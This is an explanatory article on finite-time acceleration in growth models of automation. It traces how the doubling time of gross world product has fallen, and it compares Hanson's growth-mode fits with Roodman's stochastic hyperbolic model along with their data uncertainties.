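# Finite-time acceleration in growth models of automation and the history of economic doubling times

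## What are doubling times and finite-time acceleration?

An economy's doubling time is the number of years its output takes to double. Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Davidson's (2021) *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts the doubling time of GWP at around 3,000 years ten thousand years ago and at 20 to 30 years since 1900. The ancient figure is very uncertain, but the doubling time has clearly shortened.

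Finite-time acceleration occurs when doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. A curve with this property has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity at a date one can calculate in advance. Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted such a curve to world population in 1960, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one to gross world product (GWP). Several economic models in which machines take over human work behave the same way. Hardly anyone expects infinite output, but people dispute whether advanced AI could put the world economy on the steep part of the curve before the singularity, so that output doubles within a few years instead of a few decades.

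### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows at a constant continuous rate g follows y(t) = y0·e^(g·t). It doubles when e^(g·t) = 2, so its doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g. Statistical agencies usually publish annual rates instead, which are percentage changes from one year to the next. An annual rate r corresponds to a continuous rate of ln(1 + r), so the doubling time is slightly longer than ln 2 / r.

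| Growth rate (percent a year) | Doubling time if the rate is annual (years) | Doubling time if the rate is continuous (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 693 | 693 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| 3 | 23.4 | 23.1 |
| 4.7 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| 15 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The distinction between annual and continuous growth rates hardly matters at today's rates, but it does at 100 percent. An economy growing at an annual rate of 100 percent doubles in exactly one year, while one growing at a continuous rate of 100 percent multiplies by 2.72 in a year and doubles in a little over eight months. Dividing 70 by the percentage rate to estimate the doubling time also works well only for slow growth.

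To interpret a doubling time, one has to know what is doubling. GWP equals world population times average income, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and income per person. If population grows by 1 percent a year and income per person by 2 percent, GWP doubles in about 23 years, while income per person takes about 35. For most of history, population growth made up most of GWP growth, so even when the world economy grew faster, income per person grew more slowly than GWP.

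National economies can grow much faster than the world economy. Chinese GDP grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, doubling every seven to eight years (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). Economists call this catch-up growth, because a poorer country can adopt technology that already exists elsewhere. At the frontier, among the countries with the most advanced technology and highest incomes, GDP per person has grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. GWP includes both catch-up and frontier growth. By Roodman's count, it doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of about 3.7 percent a year. China's record is some evidence that a large society can withstand very rapid growth, but much weaker evidence that the frontier or the whole world can achieve it.

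### Exponential, doubly exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth, the percentage growth rate is constant, and so is the doubling time. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises. Many such curves stay finite at every date.

Take an equation in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level:

dy/dt = k·y·ln y

Its solution is ln y(t) = ln y0 · e^(k·t). This is called doubly exponential growth because the logarithm of y itself grows exponentially. If y starts at 2, the nth doubling takes ln((n + 1)/n) / k years, which is close to 1/(k·n) when n is large. Each doubling is shorter than the one before, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings still take infinitely many years. A 1988 model of population and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee has solutions of this kind. Roodman points out that they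 can grow ever faster without reaching a singularity.

Hyperbolic growth is more violent. Here the growth rate rises with a power of the level:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with s and B both positive

Dividing by y gives the growth rate, g = s·y^B. The exponent B measures how strongly growth responds to size: each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. To solve the equation, collect the terms in y on one side,

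y^(−1−B) dy = s dt

and integrate from the starting level y0:

y0^(−B) − y^(−B) = s·B·t

y(t) = (y0^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes. When it hits zero, y is infinite. That happens at

t_c = y0^(−B) / (s·B) = 1 / (B·g0)

where g0 = s·y0^B is the growth rate at the start. Two numbers, the starting growth rate and the exponent, fix the date. The relation also holds at every later moment: the time left is always 1/(B·g), with g the growth rate just reached.

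Suppose B = 0.5 and growth starts at a continuous 3 percent a year. The blow-up then comes after 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or 66.7, years. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by the square root of 2, which cuts the remaining time to 70.7 percent of its previous value. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, the next 13.8, then 9.8, 6.9 and 4.9. These times form a geometric series whose infinite sum is 66.7 years. By year 60, the growth rate has reached 30 percent and output is 100 times its starting level, compared with six times under steady 3 percent growth, and output doubles infinitely many more times in the remaining 6.7 years.

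The date of the singularity is sensitive to B. With the same starting rate, it is 33 years away if B = 1 and 333 years away if B = 0.1. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for GWP since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55. The case B = 1 is the easiest to picture. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes one period, the curve becomes vertical at the end of the second period. Trammell and Korinek (2020) use this case in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models for non-economists.

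For any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to grow from A0 to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A0 upwards. Acceleration is of the finite-time kind if this integral is finite, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the blow-up condition. The condition holds when f(A) is A raised to any power above one, but not when it is A·log(A). Ord is writing about the capability of AI systems rather than GDP, but the same mathematics applies, as does the warning that no finite run of data can establish a singularity without an assumption about the shape of the curve. This is because the condition depends on how f behaves at all levels of A, however high. For example, growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after is superexponential, but if the pattern continued, the quantity would grow roughly as e^(0.05·t²),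 which is finite at every date.

### What the infinity means

Physics rules out infinite output in finite time. It also rules out endless exponential growth, as Trammell and Korinek observe, so the hyperbolic equation is no worse in this respect than the textbook exponential one. Modellers have in mind an economy that resembles the curve until land, energy or something else the model leaves out limits growth. Roodman quotes Johansen and Sornette, who wrote in 2001 that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

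Roodman names three omissions that become serious as growth accelerates. First, the equation treats reinvestment as continuous, with effects that spread instantly. This may cause little error when growth is 1 percent a year but a great deal when it is 1 percent an hour. Ord points out that if every round of improvement in AI capability takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so there is no singularity however large the gain from each round. Second, the equation assumes a fixed rule for how much people consume and invest, but people would change those choices as their circumstances changed. Third, it leaves out the finite flows of energy and resources that production depends on. When Roodman added a natural resource that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy began to explode and then collapsed to zero.

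The blow-up date is therefore best read as the date by which the model must already have failed. The date does not show how fast growth becomes before then. In the worked example, if the model stopped applying at year 40, growth would have reached 7.5 percent a year, which is remarkable by historical standards but far below 30 percent. Davidson answers the objection about infinities by saying that all models apply within limits and can still be informative before they reach them. That is a fair defence of using the equation, but it gives no reason to think the model still applies at 30 percent growth.

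### The parts of a growth model

The hyperbolic equation describes a curve and leaves open what drives it. Growth models supply a mechanism. Their core is a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one, the Cobb–Douglas form, is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output per combined unit of capital and labour, and is the usual measure of technology. The exponent α equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, historically about one third in rich countries. People invest a share s of output and consume the rest, so dK/dt = s·Y − δ·K, where δ is the rate at which capital wears out.

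Returns to scale describe how output changes when inputs grow together. If capital and labour both double, in effect adding a staffed copy of every factory, output also doubles, so returns to the two together are constant. If capital alone doubles, with α at one third, output rises by only 26 percent. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. The first billion make many workers more productive, but after ten billion, another billion add very little because nobody is left to use them. If TFP doubles along with capital and labour, output quadruples. Returns to all three together are increasing because a factory and its copy can use the same idea at once.

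Economists call an input accumulable if reinvesting output can raise its stock. Capital is accumulable, but human labour today is not. As a deliberate simplification, suppose that every input is accumulable and that all of them can be combined into a single stock K, with output Y = K^(1+B) and no wear and tear. Then dK/dt = s·K^(1+B), which is the hyperbolic equation again, with s now the saving rate. If the exponent on K were below one, the growth rate would fall toward zero, and if it were exactly one, growth would be exponential. With an exponent above one, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Automation matters so much in these models because it can transfer labour's work to an accumulable input.

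How completely capital can do that work depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If the price of machines relative to labour falls by 1 percent and firms respond by using 2 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. The dividing line is one. Consider the production function Y = (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε and ε is the elasticity, and hold labour at one unit:

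- With ε = 0.5, one unit of capital gives an output of 0.5. Unlimited capital raises that only to 1, because labour has become the bottleneck.
- With ε = 2, one unit of capital gives an output of 4 and a hundred units give 121. There is no ceiling.

In the rewritten *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than one. Their central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself.

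Economists also distinguish level effects from growth effects. In the standard model, where technology advances at a rate set outside the model, a country that starts saving more grows faster while its capital stock builds up, then returns to its old growth rate at a higher level of income. This is a level effect, whereas a lasting rise in the pace of technological progress would produce a growth effect. Level effects can be large. If a new technology doubled output over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 3 percent, the economy would grow about 10 percent a year for that decade and then return to 3 percent.

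### Four claims and two meanings of "explosive"

Talk of a growth explosion can refer to any of four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Claim | What happens to the doubling time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A higher constant growth rate | It falls, then stays at the new value | Growth moves from 3 to 30 percent a year and remains there |
| A rising growth rate | It keeps falling | Doubly exponential growth |
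| Infinite output at a finite date | It falls so fast that all later doublings fit into a limited time | Hyperbolic growth |
| One year of very fast growth | It drops briefly and then recovers | A large level effect, squeezed into a short period |

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without bound over unlimited time. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time. Machines that build machines can produce rapid growth without a Type II explosion. In the later version of their paper, robots that copy themselves produce growth at a constant exponential rate if their productivity is fixed, and doubly exponential growth if they steadily improve.

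A model with a singularity passes through 30 percent growth if it holds for long enough. But 30 percent growth does not imply a singularity, because an economy can grow at a steady 30 percent without ever accelerating. An accelerating economy can also grow slowly for a very long time. For example, a hyperbola with B = 0.5 that starts from growth of 0.1 percent a year reaches its singularity after 2,000 years, and growth stays below 2 percent for the first 1,900.

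Authors use the term "explosive growth" in two senses. For Davidson it means GWP growth of 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent pace, with a doubling every two to three years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) sets a stricter threshold, requiring GWP in a given year to exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut GWP by 40 percent and it then grew by 50 percent in a year, output would still be 10 percent below its old peak. However, a single year can meet the definition, so a one-off surge from rapid automation can count.

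Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use "explosive" to mean superexponential growth, whatever its speed. An economy's growth can be explosive in one sense but not the other. Constant growth of 35 percent a year would exceed the GWP threshold without being superexponential, while growth that rose gradually from 3 to 4 percent over a century would be superexponential but far below the threshold.

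## How did the doubling time fall from centuries to decades?

Most of the fall in doubling time happened in the nineteenth century. Gross world product would take more than 200 years to double at its average growth rate from 1500 to 1820, about 80 years at the rate from 1820 to 1870, and 33 years at the rate from 1870 to 1913. The shortest doubling time on record, between 14 and 15 years, came during the boom of 1950 to 1973. Growth has been slower on average since then.

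Except in the last row, the growth rates and doubling times below follow from a series Roodman assembled from older work. The population figures before 10,000 BCE come from guesses Edward Deevey published in 1960, and those from then until 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Angus Maddison supplied most of the later population figures and most of the income figures from 1 CE onward. The last row uses the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2026 forecast, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

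| Period | GWP growth (percent a year) | Population growth (percent a year) | GWP doubling time (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 1,000,000–10,000 BCE | 0.00035 | 0.00035 | about 200,000 | Roodman, from Deevey |
| Early farming, 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005 | 0.004 | about 15,000 | Roodman, from McEvedy and Jones |
| Farming, 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07 | 0.07 | about 950 | Roodman, from McEvedy and Jones, and Maddison |
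| Farming, 1–1000 | 0.04 | 0.05 | about 1,600 | Roodman, from McEvedy and Jones, and Maddison |
| Farming, 1000–1500 | 0.17 | 0.10 | about 420 | Roodman, from McEvedy and Jones, and Maddison |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31 | 0.27 | about 220 | Roodman, from Maddison |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 82 | Roodman, from Maddison |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.79 | 33 | Roodman, from Maddison |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 0.93 | 39 | Roodman, from Maddison |
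| 1950–1973 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 14.5 | Roodman, from Maddison |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 22.5 | Roodman, from Maddison |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 19 | Roodman, from Maddison, with UN and IMF data after 2010 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1 | – | 23 | IMF, from Khaleej Times |

The doubling time fell unevenly. On these figures, the world economy grew more slowly in the first thousand years CE than in the five thousand years before, and it was slightly smaller in 1400 than in 1200. Two world wars and the Depression lengthened the doubling time again after 1913. The source of growth also changed. Population growth made up nearly nine-tenths of GWP growth between 1500 and 1820, but rising income per person contributed more than half after 1870.

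### Estimating output before statistics

Nobody tried systematically to estimate a nation's income before the seventeenth century, as the magazine Asterisk points out. For earlier periods, economic historians multiply a guess at population by a guess at income per person. They express income in 1990 international dollars, converting currencies at rates that hold purchasing power constant.

The population estimates are less reliable than their wide use suggests. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones produced theirs. Their atlas gives population totals for Germany, Poland and the Maghreb in centuries for which, by its own account, almost no data exist. For 35 percent of countries, McEvedy and Jones assigned the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. They often inferred a population from the number of people they thought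 that kind of economy could feed. They also preferred one world total for 1 CE partly because it fit a smooth exponential curve better. A smooth fit to the ancient figures is therefore weak evidence that growth was smooth.

Other estimates of world population offer little independent support for the atlas's totals. The estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but Roodman notes that their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. Maddison also drew heavily on the atlas. By Guinnane's count, Maddison changed only 23 percent of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500.

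The case for low ancient incomes is stronger. The economist Brad De Long makes it in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), Equitable Growth's reprint of an earlier paper. Preindustrial people with plenty of food and land could double their numbers every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did, which means growth of about 2.5 percent a year. From 5000 BCE to 1345, the world's population grew by only 0.07 percent a year. De Long infers that most people lived barely above subsistence, and that better techniques fed more people instead of making each person richer. Skeletons also suggest low incomes, since adult men in the preindustrial farming world averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 today.

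Turning "near subsistence" into a number for each century requires a further assumption. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) used a pattern from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, in which average income was $1,165 higher when world population grew one percentage point faster. De Long applied that relationship to earlier periods, inferring ancient incomes from ancient population growth. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from the period when the world was escaping subsistence and may not hold for the millennia before. De Long's method also matches poorly with figures that Maddison published later. Maddison's figures show income per person falling slightly between 1 and 1000 CE and then rising markedly by 1500, whereas De Long's method gives a large rise followed by a small one.

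Roodman instead sets income per person at $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier, uses Maddison's figures for 1, 1000 and 1500 CE, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This method is also flawed, because world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400 in Roodman's series, while historians think the Black Death raised average incomes in Europe by killing so many workers.

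### What survives the errors

Roodman's error margins for the population figures come from HYDE, a database of past population and land use. They are plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for 1 CE, 25 percent for 1700, 5 percent for 1900 and 1 percent for 2000.

The central GWP estimates for 1 CE and 1700 imply a doubling time of about 730 years, but these margins allow a wide range. If true output was 75 percent below the estimate in 1 CE and 25 percent above it in 1700, the doubling time drops to about 360 years. If it was 75 percent above in 1 CE and 25 percent below in 1700, the doubling time rises to about 1,500 years. Even the low end is more than ten times the doubling time of 1870 to 1913, so the conclusion that the doubling time fell from centuries to decades is safe.

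Comparisons between premodern periods are much less certain. In Roodman's figures, the doubling time falls from about 1,600 years in the first millennium to 420 between 1000 and 1500. In De Long's, it falls only from about 1,070 to 680. Newer research on Europe would change the timing again. In *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, Felice puts European income per person in 1500 above $1,000, where Maddison estimated $771, which implies faster growth before 1500 and slower growth in the three centuries after.

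Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also treats the modern period as undisputedly the shortest and fastest, and the path that led to it as open to argument. The data can support a claim about the size of the change since 1800, but they are a poor basis for precise claims about how growth changed before then.

### Where "about fifteen years" comes from

Many accounts put the modern doubling time at about 15 years, a figure that comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he gave it as the current doubling time and also fitted an industrial growth mode with that doubling time. He used De Long's preferred series, which contains an unusual adjustment.

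Standard statistics value past output at recent prices, which leaves out the benefit of new kinds of goods. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800. His preferred series therefore includes an extra factor of four in growth between 1800 and 2000, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Spread evenly over the two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Output in the adjusted series grows tenfold between 1950 and 2000, doubling every 15 years, compared with about sevenfold growth and a doubling time of 17.7 years without the adjustment.

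The adjustment addresses a real weakness in GDP figures, but Roodman leaves it out, noting that goods also improved and multiplied between 800 and 1800. Official growth rates don't include such a factor of four, so the unadjusted series is the right one to compare with them.

Official growth rates differ. The IMF puts growth at 3.1 percent for 2026, down from 3.5 percent in 2025, and forecasts 3.4 percent for 2027. In June, the World Bank (2026) forecast that growth would slow from 2.9 percent in 2025 to 2.5 percent in 2026. Much of the gap arises because the IMF weights countries by purchasing power, which gives fast-growing poorer countries a larger share than the market exchange rates used for the World Bank's headline figure. The long-run series also use purchasing power, so the IMF's rate matches them more closely.

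| Series and period | Growth (percent a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| De Long, 1950–2000, adjusted for new goods | 4.7 | 15.0 |
| De Long, 1950–2000, unadjusted | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| Roodman, 2000–2019 | 3.7 | 19.0 |
| IMF forecast for 2026, from Khaleej Times | 3.1 | 22.7 |
| De Long, 1900–2000, unadjusted | 3.0 | 23.7 |
| World Bank forecast for 2026 | 2.5 | 28.1 |

The figures are compatible, because they cover different periods and use different measures. Average growth over the twentieth century was slower than growth after 1950 because it includes the years of war and depression. If that average was 2.8 percent, slightly below De Long's, the doubling time was 25 years. Without the new-goods adjustment, a doubling time of fifteen years fits only the boom of 1950 to 1973. On the IMF's measure, 20 to 25 years is a better figure for the present, and growth is not speeding up.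 In January the World Bank (2026) wrote that the 2020s were on track to be the weakest decade for global growth since the 1960s.

### Growth at the frontier

Income per person in the United States has grown much more steadily than GWP. According to Roodman, it has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, which means a doubling every 41 years. Over the last 150 years, the average is closer to 2 percent, or a doubling every 35 years. Neither electricity nor the computer produced a lasting change in the growth rate.

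Total US output has a different history because population growth slowed from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If income per person had grown at its long-run average in both decades, the doubling time of total output would have risen from about 15 years to about 29.

The world has recently grown faster than the frontier because poorer countries have been catching up. Roodman uses France to represent the frontier because data are available and because France was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times. French income per person was almost the same in 1820 as in 1400. Growth then accelerated, and between 1950 and 1973 it was fast enough to double income per person in 18 years, though part of that was recovery from the war and catch-up with the United States. Between 2000 and 2019, French income per person grew by only 0.7 percent a year, a pace at which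 doubling takes nearly a century, while world income per person grew by 2.5 percent a year.

A 19-year doubling of GWP is therefore weak evidence of how fast the most advanced economies can grow. Catch-up growth also tends to fade as the gap closes, as it did in Japan. Roodman calls it a reasonable conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less this century, which would lengthen the doubling time to 28 years or more.

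### Does productivity grow by constant amounts?

Even constant percentage growth at the frontier may be too optimistic as a baseline. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compare two descriptions of how total factor productivity (TFP) grows. In the exponential model, TFP rises by a constant percentage each year. In the additive model, it rises by a constant amount:

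A(t + 1) = A(t) + b

With US TFP set to 1 in 1947, the annual increment b is about 0.025, which was 2.5 percent growth at the start. Forty years later TFP had doubled, so the same increment was only 1.25 percent growth.

To test the models, the three economists used US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out the war years 1942 to 1946. They forecast TFP ten years ahead from each date and compared the forecasts with actual TFP. They gave the exponential model an initial weight of 90 percent. The data up to 1960 were not enough to distinguish the two models, but by the end of the sample nearly all the weight had moved to the additive model, whose mean squared forecast error was less than half that of the exponential model. The additive model also forecast better in all but one of 23 countries with data since 1950. Taiwan's TFP rose along nearly a straight line even during its "miracle" years, while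 the evidence for China was ambiguous.

The equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) produces a singularity when B is positive. Additive growth is the case B = −1, in which each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. At the postwar US increment, TFP needs 40 years for its first doubling, 80 for the next and 160 for the one after.

Output per hour slows less sharply than TFP because firms accumulate capital as productivity rises. If capital earns a third of income and keeps pace with TFP, output per hour grows as TFP to the power 1.5, and its successive doublings take about 23, 37 and 59 years. Living standards still rise by a larger amount each year, but their percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

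This is compatible with 150 years of nearly steady growth in US income per person because the increment can jump. Jones and colleagues find that it more than tripled between the pre-1930 period and 1950, and they cite earlier work in which Philippon finds another break around 1830. Occasional jumps can keep the average percentage growth rate roughly level over a century even if the rate declines between them.

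The result is good evidence against assuming that TFP will compound at a fixed rate, although the three economists acknowledge that they cannot rule out milder upward curvature. It is much weaker evidence against a future acceleration, because neither model, fitted to the data available in 1930, could have predicted the jump that followed.

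## Does the record show separate growth modes or one accelerating curve?

The long fall in doubling times can be described in two ways. One is that the world economy has passed through a few growth modes, each with a roughly constant growth rate, and that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were shifts to faster modes. The other is that growth has sped up more or less continuously as the economy expanded, and that the revolutions were bumps on a single hyperbolic curve. Both descriptions fit the broad outline of the record, and the figures for the period before 1500 are too poor to show which is right. Hanson's preferred model of separate modes and Roodman's model of a single curve both imply faster growth since 2000 than the world has had.

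### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from De Long's series, including its allowance for new goods, and replaced the population figures before 10,000 BCE with estimates reaching back two million years. To the resulting 54 data points he first fitted a sum of exponential terms:

Y(t) = Y1·2^(t/T1) + Y2·2^(t/T2) + ...

Each term has its own starting size and its own doubling time T. A fast-growing term can start too small to notice, but it eventually outgrows the others and determines how fast the whole economy grows. Four terms fitted the series with an average error of 1.8 percent, and three gave a visibly much worse fit. Hanson then combined three terms with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula instead, which gave an average error of 1.7 percent.

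| Mode | Doubling time in the sum (years) | Largest term from | Doubling time in the CES model (years) | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 909 | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 6.3 | 2020 |

Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret and suspected that it only served to slow the transition from farming to industry. In a plain sum of modes, the economy's growth rate is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. If a 15-year mode directly followed an 860-year mode, the newer mode's share of output would rise from 10 to 90 percent in about a century. The actual acceleration took several centuries, which supports Hanson's suspicion.

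The CES formula makes the speed of the changeover adjustable. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a is the CES power. With a = 1 this is the plain sum. With a very large a, output simply equals the larger of the two, so the switch is instant. As a falls towards zero, the switch takes longer and longer. The growth rate of C is still a weighted average, but the weights are now proportional to x^a and y^a, and a small power makes them more equal. Suppose the new mode is a thousand times smaller than the old one. With a = 1 it gets 0.1 percent of the weight, and with a = 0.094 it gets 34 percent. It therefore speeds up growth long before it is large, and the old mode holds growth back long after it has become small.

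Hanson's fit gave a power of 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. With those values, the weight of the farming mode takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, which is fewer than three farming doublings. The weight of the industrial mode takes about 430 years, or 68 industrial doublings. To explain the difference, Hanson argues that farming displaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

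This slow changeover also explains why the CES model's industrial doubling time is so short, at 6.3 years. The model puts the world only halfway through the transition in 2020, so the doubling time of about 15 years that Hanson took as current is a blend of the industrial figure and farming's 909 years. If the transition finished, the economy would grow nearly 12 percent a year.

### From past modes to a doubling time in weeks

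Hanson's forecast assumes that the next mode will differ from the industrial one by about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find a mode before hunting. Hanson used animal brains. The size of the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years over the last 550 million, an estimate he derived from trends in body mass and relative brain size.
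2. Divide each doubling time by the next one. In the CES model, hunting was about 150 times faster than brain growth, farming about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 145 times faster than farming.
3. Divide the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these ratios. The results are 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

Dating the next transition also requires an assumption about how much growth occurs in one mode before another takes over. If the industrial mode had to multiply output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using brain growth as the precedent gives 2072. Hanson also counted how many times each mode's own term doubled while it was the largest, which gives 2067 and 2075 from hunting and farming, or 2120 from brain growth.

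He illustrated the result with a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks and first has a noticeable effect in 2041. In this example, the economy grows by a larger factor by 2047 than it did between two million BCE and 2040. The low CES power would not make this transition slow in calendar time, because its length also depends on the gap between the two growth rates. With a gap this large, the new mode's weight would rise from 10 to 90 percent in about three years.

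All the figures above come from the May 2000 revision, but the forecast changed between versions. Hanson (1998) announced the first version in *Long-Run Growth Trends* and gave a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time. A later revision, quoted in Cold Takes, gives "roughly two weeks or less". In the December 2000 abstract, Hanson forecasts even faster growth but is more cautious about the evidence, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

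"Weakly" is the right word because human output has made only two transitions in this model, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The remaining ratio compares the growth of brains with the growth of an economy, and Hanson concedes that brain size does not translate directly into output. The close agreement among the three answers also depends on the CES formula. The same method gives next doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years when applied to the sum of four exponentials, an eightyfold range. That model has the same number of parameters as the CES model and fits almost equally well.

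There is little evidence for the hunting mode. Hanson took a population of about ten thousand in two million BCE from genetic research, and half a million around 750,000 BCE from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman objects that the genetic figure describes only the breeding population from which modern humans descend. He also found an apparent arithmetic error in Weiss's paper, where the stated area and population density multiply to 9.65 million people. If that figure were right, the population around 750,000 BCE would have been more than twice the roughly four million usually assumed for 10,000 BCE, and there would be no hunting growth mode to extrapolate from.

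Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World product rose 37-fold in his series. The sum of exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise, and the CES model, which Hanson prefers, forecast a 22-fold rise. The CES model got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the method estimates speeds better than dates. He did not discuss the effect of De Long's allowance for new goods, which doubles measured growth over the century. Without it, output rose about 19-fold. The allowance also affects the data before 1900, so the success of the forecast depends partly on it.

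Roodman also raises a conceptual difficulty: taken literally, the model has every later mode already under way among our ape-like ancestors. In the sum of exponentials, the 15-year mode would have doubled about 440 times between 4700 BCE and 1903, so its output at the start would have been smaller than in 1903 by a factor of around 10^132, far less than one person's output. Hanson answers that a new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That is reasonable, but the fitted equations do not include such a threshold.

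### The hyperbolic reading

The older view is that growth follows one accelerating curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the hyperbolic equation to two thousand years of population estimates. They argued that exponential growth needs no interaction between people, because two separate groups growing at the same rate also grow at that rate when counted together. But people do interact, by competing for resources and copying one another's innovations, so the growth rate may depend on how many of them there are.

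The population curve in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" reaches infinity on the date in its title, but it stopped matching actual growth long before then. The time left before a singularity is 1/(B·g), where g is the annual growth rate, and the fitted exponent B was close to one. The curve therefore implied population growth of about 3.7 percent a year by 2000 and more than 12 percent by 2019. Actual growth averaged 1.2 percent a year between those dates.

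Roodman applied the same idea to GWP, but with a model in which history could have gone differently:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The s term represents hyperbolic growth from reinvested output. The δ term represents steady decay, since δ is negative in the fits. The last term adds continuous random shocks, with dW as the source of randomness and σ setting its strength. A plague or an early invention therefore shifts the whole later path. Small economies tend to decay and large ones to explode, although chance can lead an economy to either outcome.

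Roodman's preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, sampled every ten years after 1950, and gives B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, half the simulated histories explode by 2047, and the probability of never exploding is about 10^−69. When Roodman ran simulated histories forward from 10,000 BCE, actual gross world product stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles.

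That tiny probability is the chance that the model's own shocks would push an economy of today's size back into decay, assuming the equation and its fitted parameters are right. The choice of data also makes a great difference. When Roodman added three guesses about population before 10,000 BCE and used annual data after 1950, the median year of explosion moved only to 2060, but a simulated history starting in one million BCE had a 98 percent chance of never taking off.

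Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient data matter by scaling GWP down and then up, with the largest adjustments in the earliest periods. The median date moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. This suggests that an error in the same direction throughout would matter little, but the check doesn't cover an error in a single period, such as an undercount in 1 CE, which would change the shape of the curve.

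The date of infinity has been less stable from one exercise to another:

| Fit | Data end in | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, population | about 1960 | 2026 |
| Hanson, simple hyperbola for world product | 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, De Long's GWP series | 2000 | 2022 (median) |
| Roodman, his own GWP series | 2000 | 2031 (median) |
| Roodman, his own GWP series | 2019 | 2047 (median) |
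| Roodman, population | 2019 | 2175 (median) |

Three of the six projected dates have already passed. In Roodman's series, adding 19 years of data delayed the projected explosion by 16 years, so the expected wait shrank by only three years.

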